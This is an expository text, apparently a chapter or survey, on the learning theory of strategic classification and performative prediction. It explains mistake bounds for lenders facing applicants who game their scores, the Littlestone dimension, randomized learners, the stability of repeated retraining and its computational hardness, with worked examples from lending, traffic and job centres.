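*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, describes evidence from government programmes. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied the eligibility rule for a social programme. After local officials learned how the rule worked, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotal reports of families hiding assets and borrowing and lending children. As with the New York teachers, the people who learned the rule included officials who could act on it for many applicants at once, so a model of individual applicants and their costs may miss a large part of the response.

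People may also respond when they can only guess at the rule. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. A lender or government that collects new data to learn how people respond can therefore change what people report just by asking.

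## Repeated decisions and the count of mistakes

So far the lender has collected its records first and published a rule afterwards. If it revises the rule after every application, the PAC setting no longer fits. Applicants respond to the rule in force, so each past rule has shaped the data collected under it. The applications need not be independent draws either, since the Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards could choose each application after seeing how the lender had treated the earlier ones. Mistakes also count from the first application, including any defaults that result if the lender approves everyone for a while to see their true features.

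*Online learning* drops the assumption that cases are drawn from a distribution. An adversary picks the cases one at a time, based on everything that has happened so far, and the learner tries to keep its total number of mistakes low.

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

In the simplest version, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s, the learner receives an instance in each round, predicts its label and then finds out the true label. There is no gaming, and some rule in the class H labels every instance correctly.

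If H is finite, the learner can use the *halving algorithm*, which predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict and then discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. A lender choosing among 1,000 cut-offs therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many applicants the adversary sends, because a tenth mistake would leave less than one rule.

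*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2021) describes how to find the best possible guarantee for any class. A *mistake tree* has an instance at each branching point and one branch for each of the two labels. H shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in H gives each instance on the path the label of the branch taken. For example, a tree might have a score of 500 at the top, 250 on its "repays" branch and 750 on its "defaults" branch. Cut-offs shatter this tree because 200, 400, 600 and 800 each fit one of its four paths. The *Littlestone dimension* of H is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

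An adversary with a shattered tree of depth d can force d mistakes. It presents the instance at the root, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the correct label and repeats from the next instance. When it reaches a leaf, some rule in H still agrees with every label it has given.

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes. It considers the rules that would remain after each possible label and predicts the label whose remaining rules have the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1. If both sets of remaining rules still had dimension d, joining their shattered trees under the current instance would give a shattered tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the definition of d.

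### Cut-offs on the line

The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, because any set of points that H shatters can be arranged into a shattered tree, with one point used throughout each level. It can be much larger. Cut-offs on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

The adversary first presents an applicant with a score of 0.5. If the lender predicts repayment, the applicant defaults, so the true cut-off is above 0.5 and the next applicant has a score of 0.75. If the lender predicts default, the applicant repays and the next one has a score of 0.25. After 20 mistakes, the cut-off lies in an interval about a millionth wide, but that interval still contains infinitely many possible cut-offs, so the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever. If there are only 1,000 possible cut-offs, the Littlestone dimension is 9, and with 100,000 it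 is 16. Bun and colleagues note that half-spaces also have bounded VC dimension and unbounded Littlestone dimension.

The difficulty comes entirely from the adversary's choice of scores. Suppose instead that applicants arrive independently from one distribution, and the lender always uses the lowest score so far among people who repaid as its cutoff. The lender errs on applicant number m only if that applicant has the lowest score among all those who repay in the first m, which has probability at most 1/m. Summing these probabilities over the first 1,000 applicants gives at most 7.5 expected mistakes, even if scores can be any real number.

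Some infinite classes are easy to learn even against an adversary. If each rule accepts exactly one feature value, the lender can refuse everyone until somebody turns out to be creditworthy. That one mistake identifies the rule, so the Littlestone dimension is 1.

### When the lender sees true features first

When people can respond, the lender publishes a rule in each round, an applicant changes features to get approved if the manipulation graph allows it, and the lender then learns the true label. Suppose that the lender knows the graph, that each applicant can present at most k values besides their own, and that some rule in H makes no mistakes once people respond to it.

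If the lender sees each applicant's original features before publishing that round's rule, Cohen and colleagues prove that about d log k mistakes are enough, where d is the Littlestone dimension of H. The lender can publish a rule that accepts only the applicant's current features, or one that accepts nothing. Either way, the applicant has no reason to change them, and the lender only has to decide whether to approve.

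The factor log k arises because, when the lender wrongly refuses someone, it can't tell which of the values this person could have presented the perfect rule accepts. It knows only that the rule accepts at least one of these k + 1 values. The method of Cohen and colleagues therefore runs many copies of an ordinary online learner and follows their weighted majority. After a wrong refusal, the method replaces each copy that voted to refuse with up to k + 1 new ones, each trained on a different guess of an accepted value. These new copies share half of the old copy's weight. After a wrong approval, the method halves the weight of each copy that voted to approve and corrects that copy.

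Every mistake by the lender reduces the total weight by at least a quarter. The copy whose guesses are all correct makes at most d mistakes, and each divides its weight by at most 2(k + 1). Since this copy's weight can't exceed the total, the lender makes at most 4d ln(2(k + 1)) mistakes. For d = 1, the lender makes at most 12 mistakes with ten moves per person and at most 30 with a thousand.

The earlier example of three applicants and eight referees shows that the logarithm is sometimes necessary. The adversary sends the applicants one after another, without letters. For each one, half of the remaining rules would approve and half would refuse, so the adversary can declare either decision wrong. It forces three mistakes, which is log₂ 8, although the class has Littlestone dimension 1.

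### When the lender sees only altered features

If the lender has to publish its rule before it knows who will apply, and then sees only the altered features, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) prove this in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* with the following example.

There are k certificates, and each applicant starts with either one certificate or a plain file. Applicants with a plain file can obtain any certificate. Applicants with a certificate can hide it and present a plain file, but cannot exchange it for another. Each rule in the class accepts one certificate and nothing else. Under the perfect rule, everyone with a plain file obtains the right certificate, so they all repay. Among those who start with a certificate, only holders of the right one repay.

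| What the lender's rule accepts | Whom the adversary sends | Rules that the case contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain files | A defaulter who hides a certificate | One, but the lender can't tell which |
| Nothing | Someone with a plain file who would repay | None |
| Certificate i, but not plain files | A defaulter who holds certificate i | Rule i |

The lender is wrong every time, and each mistake eliminates at most one rule. With ten certificates, the adversary can force nine mistakes on any deterministic lender before only one rule is left. A lender that saw the original features first would make at most one mistake here. It would approve everyone with a plain file and refuse everyone with a certificate until it wrongly refused a good borrower, whose certificate would reveal the right rule.

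The halving algorithm does worse than nine mistakes, because there is no limit on how many it can make. Each certificate is accepted by only one rule, so the majority vote is always to refuse. The adversary can send good borrowers with plain files forever, and the lender will refuse them all without eliminating any rules.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang repair the algorithm by lowering the threshold. Their lender accepts a value if at least a fraction 1/(k + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. If it wrongly approves someone, it can discard every rule that accepts the value presented, which is at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining rules. If it wrongly refuses someone, that person had no reason to move, so the lender sees their true features. Fewer than 1/(k + 2) of the rules accept each of the k + 1 values within reach, so more than 1/(k + 2) accept none of them, and the lender can discard those rules.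 It therefore makes at most (k + 2) ln|H| mistakes. With 1,000 rules and ten possible moves per person, the limit is 82, compared with nine when nobody responds.

This lower threshold explains the exponential gap between log k and k. A lender that sees the applicant can follow the majority, so each mistake removes a constant fraction of the weight. A lender that doesn't see the applicant must accept values with little support, because an applicant may have k + 1 routes to approval, each supported by a different small group of rules. A wrong acceptance then eliminates only one small group. For Littlestone dimension d, Cohen and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner makes at least d(k − 1) mistakes in the worst case, and that some deterministic learner makes at most order dk log k.

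PAC learning has no such gap, because the lender can approve everyone during training.

### An exact count for each class and graph

Bounds that depend only on k can be far too pessimistic. If the lender has 1,000 whole-number cut-offs and applicants can add up to 100 points, (k + 2) ln|H| is 704. But the lender can always publish the middle remaining cut-off. If the lender wrongly approves someone, the right cut-off is higher, and if it wrongly refuses someone, the right cut-off is lower. Each mistake eliminates half of those remaining, so nine mistakes are still enough.

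Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, define a measure that gives the exact number of mistakes for every class and graph. They change the mistake tree so that its branches match what the lender can observe. At the node for an applicant with original features x, one branch represents a wrong refusal, which the lender sees at x. Each value v that the applicant could present has its own branch, which represents a wrong approval at v.

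For each path through the tree, some rule in H must be consistent with all the branches. A wrong refusal at x requires that the rule approve x after people respond, while a wrong approval at v requires only that the rule refuse at least one person who could have presented v, because the lender doesn't know who did. The *strategic Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest such tree, and it equals the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee. To force that many mistakes, the adversary first uses the learner's rules to choose a path, then finds a rule that fits the path and works backwards to original features consistent with that rule.

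The optimal learner accepts a value v exactly when a default at v would lower the dimension of the remaining rules. In an extreme case, there are infinitely many feature values and everyone can present any of them. Every rule then approves either everybody or nobody, so one mistake is enough to find out which is right. The strategic Littlestone dimension is therefore 1, although the bounds based on k are infinite.

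### When the lender does not know the moves

All these learners use the graph to work out which rules a mistake contradicts. Cohen and colleagues also study a lender that has n rules and a list of n candidate graphs. It sees both the original and the altered features, but only after publishing its rule. For some lists, the adversary can force n − 1 mistakes on any deterministic learner, which is the most the lender would make by simply using one rule until it makes a mistake and then moving on to the next.

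A learner can guarantee fewer mistakes if the candidate graphs largely agree. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang give a learner whose mistakes grow with the number of moves a person would have if all the candidate graphs were combined, but only with the logarithm of the number of graphs. A lender with a short list of everything an applicant might do can therefore learn without knowing which of those actions are really possible.

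### Drawing the rule at random

The adversary in the certificate example relies on knowing which rule the lender will publish. Suppose instead that the adversary must choose the applicant before the lender draws one of the remaining rules at random and publishes it. A defaulter who holds certificate i is approved only if the lender draws rule i. Otherwise the lender refuses the applicant, sees the certificate and eliminates rule i without making a mistake. With ten certificates, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2, or about 1.9, compared with nine for a deterministic lender. In ordinary online learning, randomizing never improves the best guarantee by more than a factor of 2.

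Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, proved in February 2026 that randomizing does not always help this much. Theirs is the first lower bound that applies to randomized learners. In T rounds, the adversary can force a number of mistakes of order

min(√(dT), dk).

In their construction, there are n certificates and n kinds of applicant, and kind i can obtain every certificate except number i. Each rule again accepts a single certificate. The adversary secretly picks one kind and repeatedly sends defaulters of that kind. Only the rule that accepts their missing certificate refuses them, so a lender who picks a rule at random is nearly always wrong, and each mistake eliminates only the rule used. The lender could identify the kind by approving everyone, but the construction includes other applicants whom the adversary sends if the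 lender is too likely to try this.

Hutton and colleagues also give a randomized learner that makes at most order √(dT log k) mistakes. This improves on the deterministic bound of dk log k when T is below about dk² log k, which is about 46,000 applicants for d = 1 and k = 100, ignoring constants. Once T exceeds dk², the lower bound is of order dk, so randomizing can save at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case. They assume that the lender knows the graph, because Shao, Blum and Montasser showed in 2023 that the number of mistakes must otherwise grow in proportion to |H|.

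### Mixing random rules with accepting everyone

For a finite class, the algorithm of Hutton and colleagues is short. The lender keeps a list of rules that no evidence has contradicted, which at first contains all of H. It sets p = √(ln|H|/T), or 1 if that is smaller. In each round:

1. With probability p, it accepts everyone, sees the applicant's true features and label, and deletes every rule that would have been wrong about this person.
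2. Otherwise, it publishes a rule drawn at random from the list and leaves the list unchanged.

Let q be the share of rules on the list that would be wrong about the next applicant. If q is small, a random rule will probably be right. If q is large, accepting everyone would shorten the list considerably. The adversary picks the applicant without knowing whether the lender will accept everyone or use a random rule, so it can't choose someone likely to cause a mistake in step 2 without also risking a large deletion in step 1.

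The bound follows by adding up the two kinds of mistake. The lender accepts everyone in about pT rounds, and at worst each of these is a mistake. In any round, the chance of a mistake from a random rule is (1 − p)q. The expected fall in the logarithm of the list's length is at least pq, because accepting everyone multiplies the length by 1 − q. Over all rounds the logarithm can fall by at most ln|H|, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

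pT + ((1 − p)/p) ln|H|,

which is less than 2√(T ln|H|).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, p is 2.6%, so the lender accepts everyone about 263 times and expects at most 519 mistakes in total. The deterministic bound, (k + 2) ln|H|, is 704 mistakes if each applicant has k = 100 moves and 82 if each has ten. With a million applicants, the randomized bound rises to about 5,250, which is worse than even the bound of 999 for trial and error.

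### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, the learner's *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the best single rule in H would have made if people had responded to that rule throughout. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's error rate approaches that of the best rule or falls below it.

Deterministic learners can't achieve this. In the certificate example, the adversary can keep giving the replies in the table forever. The lender is then wrong about every applicant, while the best of the ten rules is wrong about at most a tenth of them.

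For randomized learners that publish the drawn rule, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang proved a regret bound of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Their learner accepts everyone at random moments and updates its weights on the rules only then. Hutton and colleagues reduced the bound to order √(T log|H|), which is the best possible rate even when nobody responds to the rule. Their learner draws rules in proportion to their weights, accepts everyone with a small probability and also updates the weights after refusals. Every refusal reveals true features, because someone who can't get approved has no reason to change them. The learner also corrects for some applicants being less likely than others to reveal their features. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, √(T ln|H|) is 263, compared with about 2,000 for the earlier bound, ignoring constants in both.

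The learner has to be improper, because the rule that accepts everyone may not belong to H. Hutton and colleagues prove that proper learners can't reach the same rate. Their regret is at least of order

min(√(T log|H|) + |H|, √(T|H| log|H|)).

With the same numbers, this is about 1,260 instead of 263. In the construction with n kinds of applicant, a proper learner can only try certificates one at a time, so it makes a mistake for nearly every rule it eliminates.

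### Why the lender should reveal the draw

These results require the lender to show applicants the drawn rule before they respond. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang prove that regret can grow in proportion to T if the lender instead announces only the probabilities and draws the rule afterwards, even though applicants then can't aim at a particular rule.

Suppose the lender draws one of ten certificates with equal probability. If it reveals the draw, a good borrower with a plain file obtains that certificate and is always approved. If it doesn't, the borrower has to guess, and the lender wrongly refuses them 90% of the time. A defaulter who already holds a certificate has a 10% chance of approval either way, so secrecy harms the good borrower without reducing the defaulter's chance of approval.

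Other probabilities don't solve the problem. Suppose changing features costs nothing. If the lender accepts plain files with probability at least 1/2, the adversary sends a defaulter who can hide a certificate. If it accepts some certificate with probability at least 1/2, the adversary sends a defaulter who holds that certificate. If it accepts every kind of file with probability below 1/2, the adversary sends a good borrower with a plain file. The lender is therefore wrong on at least half of the applicants, while the best rule is wrong on at most a tenth of them, so the regret over 10,000 applicants is at least 4,000.

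A lender could also conceal its current rule, leaving applicants to infer it from past ones, as students do when universities publish last year's admission cut-offs. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Concealing the rule can then multiply a deterministic learner's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten for γ = 0.9. In other cases the factor is the largest number of feature values from which people can reach the same value.

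Part of the damage comes from refusals becoming less informative. Someone who misjudges the current rule may change their features and still be refused, so the lender can no longer assume that refused applicants have shown their true features.

These are worst-case results, and secrecy can help in practice. In the Kenyan experiment, hiding the formula made both rules more accurate.

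## When predictions change the whole distribution

A manipulation graph lists the moves open to each person separately. It can't describe the response to a traffic forecast, because the delay on a road depends on how many other drivers change their route. It also doesn't fit a job centre that sends people to training when a model predicts long unemployment, since the training may get them a job even if they never try to change the prediction.

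Perdomo and colleagues cover all such cases with a response map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that follows when someone deploys it. Gaming is the special case in which D(θ) comes from individual moves. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ).

Here z is a case with its features and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on it. If ℓ counts wrong decisions, the performative risk is the error in use from the lending examples.

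### Stable rules and optimal rules

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), the distribution that the model itself causes. Someone who deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains gets the same model back.

Take the earlier road with an 80% chance of heavy traffic, where each prediction halves its own chance of coming true.

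| What the app predicts | Chance of heavy traffic afterwards | Error of "heavy" on these data | Error of "clear" on these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Clear | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The performative risk is 60% for "heavy" and 90% for "clear", so "heavy" is optimal. But "heavy" isn't stable, because on the data it produces, "clear" would be wrong only 40% of the time. "Clear" isn't stable either, so an app that retrains on its latest data will alternate between the two forever. Half the time it will predict "clear", which is wrong 90% of the time.

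A rule can also be stable without being optimal. In the lending example with scores uniform on [0, 1], every published cut-off from 0.65 to 0.7 is stable, but only 0.7 is optimal. At 0.65, the lender sees an error of 5%, and no other cut-off does better on the same records. The lender can't tell from those records that applicants would respond to 0.7 in a way that brings the error to zero. The stable cut-offs are the same ones that appeared earlier as Nash equilibria. More generally, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* matches stable models to Nash equilibria and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria.

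### When repeated retraining converges

Suppose the app forecasts a road's average delay in minutes, and its loss is the squared error. A forecast of θ minutes keeps some drivers away, so the average delay becomes 30 − θ/2. The best forecast for a given set of records is their average, so retraining replaces θ with 30 − θ/2. If the first forecast is 30, repeated retraining gives 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 20.

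If drivers respond four times as strongly and the delay is 60 − 2θ, a forecast of 20 is still stable, but retraining from any other forecast moves away from it. A forecast of 21 leads to 18, then 24, 12 and 36.

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that separates the two cases. It uses three numbers:

- L limits the strength of the response. If two models are a distance d apart, their distributions are at most Ld apart in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
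- β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when a case moves by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ, a property called *strong convexity*.

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns after θ has been in use. With a single parameter, the expected slope of the loss over D(θ) is zero at G(θ). Replacing D(θ) with D(θ′) changes that slope by at most βL|θ − θ′|. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the point where it crosses zero can shift by at most this amount divided by γ:

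|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ ρ |θ − θ′|, where ρ = Lβ/γ.

The argument for many parameters is the same, with gradients instead of slopes. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most ρ. There is then exactly one stable model, and after t rounds the distance to it is at most ρ^t times the starting distance. By this bound, the distance falls by at least 99% within seven rounds if ρ = 0.5, and within 459 rounds if ρ = 0.99.

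For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals L, which is 0.5 in the first version of the traffic example and 2 in the second. Retraining can fail to converge even at ρ = 1. For example, if the delay is 40 − θ, a forecast of 21 produces a delay of 19, and retraining then gives a forecast of 19, which produces a delay of 21.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to classification error, the quantity that PAC learning bounds. The number of mistakes is not a strongly convex loss, because it stays constant as a cut-off moves and then jumps when a decision changes. A lender could train on a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss with a penalty on large parameters. Retraining would then converge to a model that is stable for the substitute but may not be stable for the number of mistakes.

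A heavy enough penalty makes γ large enough to bring ρ below 1, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that it can also remove the useful stable models. In the version where the delay is 60 − 2θ, adding a penalty of 2θ² to the squared error lowers ρ from 2 to 2/3. Retraining now converges to a forecast of 12 minutes, but the actual delay is 36 minutes.

For neural networks, distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how differently people will respond, since very different parameters can give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. According to Rodemann and colleagues, this approach doesn't need the loss to be convex, but it needs stronger assumptions about how people respond.

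### Retraining towards the worst model

In the traffic example, the stable forecast of 20 minutes is also optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2KL/γ apart, where K limits how fast the loss changes as a case changes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be larger than the whole range of available models, and that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of them all.

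Their abstract example can describe a shop that chooses an advertising level θ between 0 and 1. Advertising brings in θz and costs θ²/2, where z is the public's interest in the product. Interest depends on how much the shop advertises, with z = 0.8θ. If the shop treats measured interest as fixed, it will choose θ = z. Starting from θ = 1, repeated retraining therefore lowers the level to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on toward zero. The true profit at level θ is 0.8θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 1 and lowest at θ = 0. Here ρ is 0.8, so the convergence theorem applies and guarantees that retraining converges to the least profitable level.

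Miller and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which a learner can minimize the performative risk directly. If ρ is at most 1/2 and the response map satisfies a further condition on intermediate models, the performative risk is convex. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, so a learner can find the optimum by trying models and measuring their losses. The advertising example shows that the limit of 1/2 cannot be raised.

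For some responses, the performative risk is convex however large ρ is. One of their examples is a forecast of an election margin that shifts the actual margin by an amount proportional to the forecast. In such cases they suggest estimating the response map and then choosing the best model for the estimated map. When the delay is 60 − 2θ, forecasts of 15 and 25 minutes lead to delays of 30 and 10. From those two results the app can work out the line and calculate that 20 is the right forecast, which retraining would never find. The app would need more trials if the delays were noisy, but it would still be using the differences in outcome between models, which retraining ignores.

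### Learning from old data alone

Retraining requires several deployments. A PAC learner gets one sample, from before anyone has responded, and has to choose a rule that will work afterwards. Kirev and colleagues define *performative PAC learnability* for this situation. A class H is learnable for a given response map if some learner and some sample size m(ε, δ) guarantee, for every original distribution D, that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner returns a rule h in H with

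PR(h) ≤ min PR(h′) + ε,

where the minimum is over all h′ in H. The target is therefore an optimal rule, and stability plays no part. The definition lets the learner know the response map, though not D, because the old records contain no information about the response.

Their main results concern *linear label shifts*, in which features stay the same and the prediction changes the chance of each outcome. Let p(x) be the chance that a case with features x had label 1 in the old data. After deployment, the chance is

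- a₁p(x) + a₂ if h predicts 1,
- a₃p(x) + a₄ if h predicts 0.

The road in the table has a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.5 and a₄ = 0.5, where label 1 means heavy traffic. If a job centre trains everyone predicted to be at risk, and training halves the chance of long unemployment, then a₁ = 0.5, a₃ = 1 and a₂ = a₄ = 0.

A prediction of 1 is wrong with probability 1 − a₁p(x) − a₂, and a prediction of 0 is wrong with probability a₃p(x) + a₄. The learner doesn't know p(x), but both expressions are linear in p(x) and the old label y equals p(x) on average, so the learner can use y in place of p(x). Each old record then contributes 1 − a₁y − a₂ if h predicts 1 and a₃y + a₄ if h predicts 0. The average of these contributions over the sample is an unbiased estimate of PR(h).

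Suppose 80 of 100 old records of the road show heavy traffic. If the rule predicts "heavy", each of those 80 counts as half a mistake and each of the other 20 as a full one. The total is 60, which matches the performative risk of 60%. If the rule predicts "clear", each of the 80 counts as a full mistake and each of the 20 as half, which gives 90%.

Kirev and colleagues prove that every class PAC learnable in the ordinary sense stays learnable under any known linear label shift. The learner minimizes the new estimate instead of the sample error. The estimate depends on a rule only through the labels the rule assigns, so a finite VC dimension still gives uniform convergence.

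The number of records needed can even fall. For the traffic app, every record contributes either 0.5 or 1, a range half as wide as the usual 0 to 1, and the finite-class bound is proportional to the square of that range. With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the app needs 2,442 records instead of 9,765. But every rule has a performative risk of at least 50%, so the rule it learns may be wrong most of the time.

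### Accuracy is not the purpose of a referral

A low performative risk means only that predictions come true. In the job-centre example, predicting long unemployment is wrong with probability 1 − p(x)/2, and predicting a quick return to work is wrong with probability p(x). The optimal rule therefore predicts long unemployment, and offers training, only when p(x) is above 2/3. A rule that ignored the response would set the threshold at 1/2. Everyone between the two thresholds misses out on training because it would probably have made the prediction false. If training cut the risk of long unemployment by 80% instead of 50%, the threshold would rise to 5/6, and the centre would refer fewer people to training even though it worked better.

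The same problem appears in experiments by Kirev and colleagues. In a simulated medical example, a pessimistic prognosis makes the disease more likely to progress. When this effect is strongest, the disease is certain to progress in anyone who receives that prognosis, so the learner reaches 100% accuracy by giving it to everyone. A job centre or hospital would have to put the outcomes it cares about into the loss, because none of these theorems supplies them.

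### When the learner knows the map only roughly

A learner needs values for a₁ to a₄ but may know only an interval for each. Let η be the total length of the four intervals. Kirev and colleagues show that if the learner uses the midpoints, its performative risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most η plus a sampling error that vanishes as records accumulate. They also prove that no learner can guarantee an excess below η/4, however many old records it has.

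The proof uses two worlds that produce the same records. Suppose a road has a 50% chance of heavy traffic. Predicting "clear" raises that chance to 75%, so the prediction is wrong with probability 0.75. Predicting "heavy" multiplies the original 50% chance by a₁. The learner knows only that a₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so η is 0.2.

| True value of a₁ | Error of predicting "heavy" | Error of predicting "clear" | Better prediction |
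|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 75% | Clear |
| 0.6 | 70% | 75% | Heavy |

The old records predate any prediction, so they look the same in both worlds. Any learner chooses one of the two predictions with probability at least 1/2, and in one of the worlds that choice is worse by five percentage points (η/4). This resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, except that extra records don't help at all. A learner can distinguish the two worlds only by trying the predictions or by using outside knowledge of how drivers behave.

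### Shifts in the features

Kirev and colleagues extend their theorem to maps that change features as well as labels, under three conditions:

1. Deployment never produces cases that were impossible before.
2. No case becomes more than M times as likely as it was.
3. The factor by which a case (x, y) becomes more or less likely depends on the rule only through its prediction h(x).

The learner can then multiply each mistake on an old record by that record's factor, which again gives an unbiased estimate of the performative risk. The required number of records grows with M², so a response that makes some cases three times as likely may require nine times as many records. Kirev and colleagues added the third condition in a second version of their paper, after a reviewer found an error in the proof.

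These conditions do not hold when applicants game a cut-off. When scores are real numbers, a tenth of all applicants may end up at exactly 0.6, a score that originally had probability zero. Rounding scores to whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 satisfies the first two conditions, but not the third. Cut-offs of 500 and 600 both accept a score of 600, but if applicants can add up to 100 points, the cut-off of 600 makes that score about a hundred times as common, while the cut-off of 500 leaves it as common as before. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier examples in which gaming makes a learnable class unlearnable.

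### An experiment in which retraining oscillates

Kirev and colleagues also tested retraining on a public set of credit records, where label 1 means the borrower defaulted. They kept the features fixed and, in each round, drew new labels according to the shift caused by the previous classifier. With one choice of a₁ to a₄, retraining settled on the same classifier that they got by minimizing the performative risk directly. With a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.48 and a₄ = 0.52, it kept alternating between two classifiers.

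After a prediction of repayment, the chance of default is at least 52%, so the next classifier should predict default. After a prediction of default, the chance is 0.8p(x), which is below 50% for anyone whose original risk was below 62.5%, so the next classifier should predict repayment for these borrowers. Their predictions therefore flip in every round. Direct minimization avoids this flipping and predicts default whenever the original risk is above 37.5%.

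In these experiments and others on income data, the advantage of minimizing performative risk over ordinary ERM grew with the strength of the response. But the responses were simulated with the same formula that the learner used, so the results show what a learner gains from a correct response map but not how often real borrowers respond linearly.

### When the sample reacts as well

Rodemann and colleagues prove guarantees for samples that have already changed in response to the predictions. They assume no formula for the response but, much like Perdomo and colleagues, require a strongly convex loss and a limit on how strongly the distribution responds.

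Suppose at most m of the n people in the sample change in each round of retraining. The bounds contain an ordinary sampling term, which shrinks as n grows, and a second term that depends on the share m/n. If 3% of people react, the second term is the same for a sample of a thousand people as for a million. It also grows with the number of retraining rounds, exponentially if the response is strong. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

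In the worst case, people in the sample change to match the predictions, while people in the population change to contradict them. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people in both groups before anyone reacts, and 3% of each group then react. If the 3% in the sample are people the model had misjudged, their changes lower the measured error to 7%. If the 3% in the population are people it had judged correctly, their changes raise the error there to 13%. More testing on the sample would only measure the 7% more precisely.

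Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. They predicted which of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 would stay unemployed. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's loss in the population exceeds its training loss by at most about 0.3. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and the data's response to the predictions for 0.29. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a logistic loss of 0.69, so a bound of 0.3 is too loose to show much about how well the retrained model would work across Germany.

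The records don't show which of the changes a prediction caused, and Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration. In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, they simulated referring between 1% and 50% of the people at highest predicted risk to training, and assumed that everyone referred found work. The bound on the gap grew as the centre helped more people.

They advise deploying the first model, trained before anyone reacted, and using the later samples only to estimate how many people will react. Their formula, applied to the first German sample, gives 95% confidence that at most 3.13% of the population would react. This assumes that the population reacts at the same rate as the sample, which may be false if the company tested its app only in San Francisco.

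These guarantees are also weaker than those of Kirev and colleagues, because they compare the deployed model with the best model for the distribution that the deployed model has caused. A model that does as well as that best model is stable, but the advertising example shows how bad a stable model can be.

### Finding a stable model beyond the threshold

When ρ is 1 or more, retraining may fail to find a stable model even if one exists. Other algorithms probably can't find one efficiently in general either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proved in January 2026 that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find, and its best-known member is computing a Nash equilibrium. An efficient algorithm for finding approximately stable models would therefore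 also compute Nash equilibria efficiently, which most researchers think is impossible.

The result holds even for squared error and a linear response. In the traffic example, a linear response gives an equation that is easy to solve. The hard cases have many parameters, each confined between 0 and 1, and the difficulty is working out which of them end up at 0 or 1.

The point above 1 at which the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required. At a tolerance of about 0.00015, the problem is hard for values of ρ up to 1.01. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for when ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller amount, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt. A separate result shows, without any unproved assumption about PPAD, that any method that retrains on the data from one model after another may need exponentially many rounds.

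### Mixing several models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both the hardness and the cases in which no stable model exists by letting the learner keep several models and draw one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if, on the pooled data it produces, its average loss is no higher than that of any single model.

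One of their examples could describe a school that forecasts each student's chance of graduating. If the forecast is 50% or less, the student gets extra support and graduates. If it is higher, the student gets none and drops out. No forecast is stable here, and a school that retrains on its latest data alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Abrupt responses can also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools in which the graduation rate changed abruptly at the cut-off for support.

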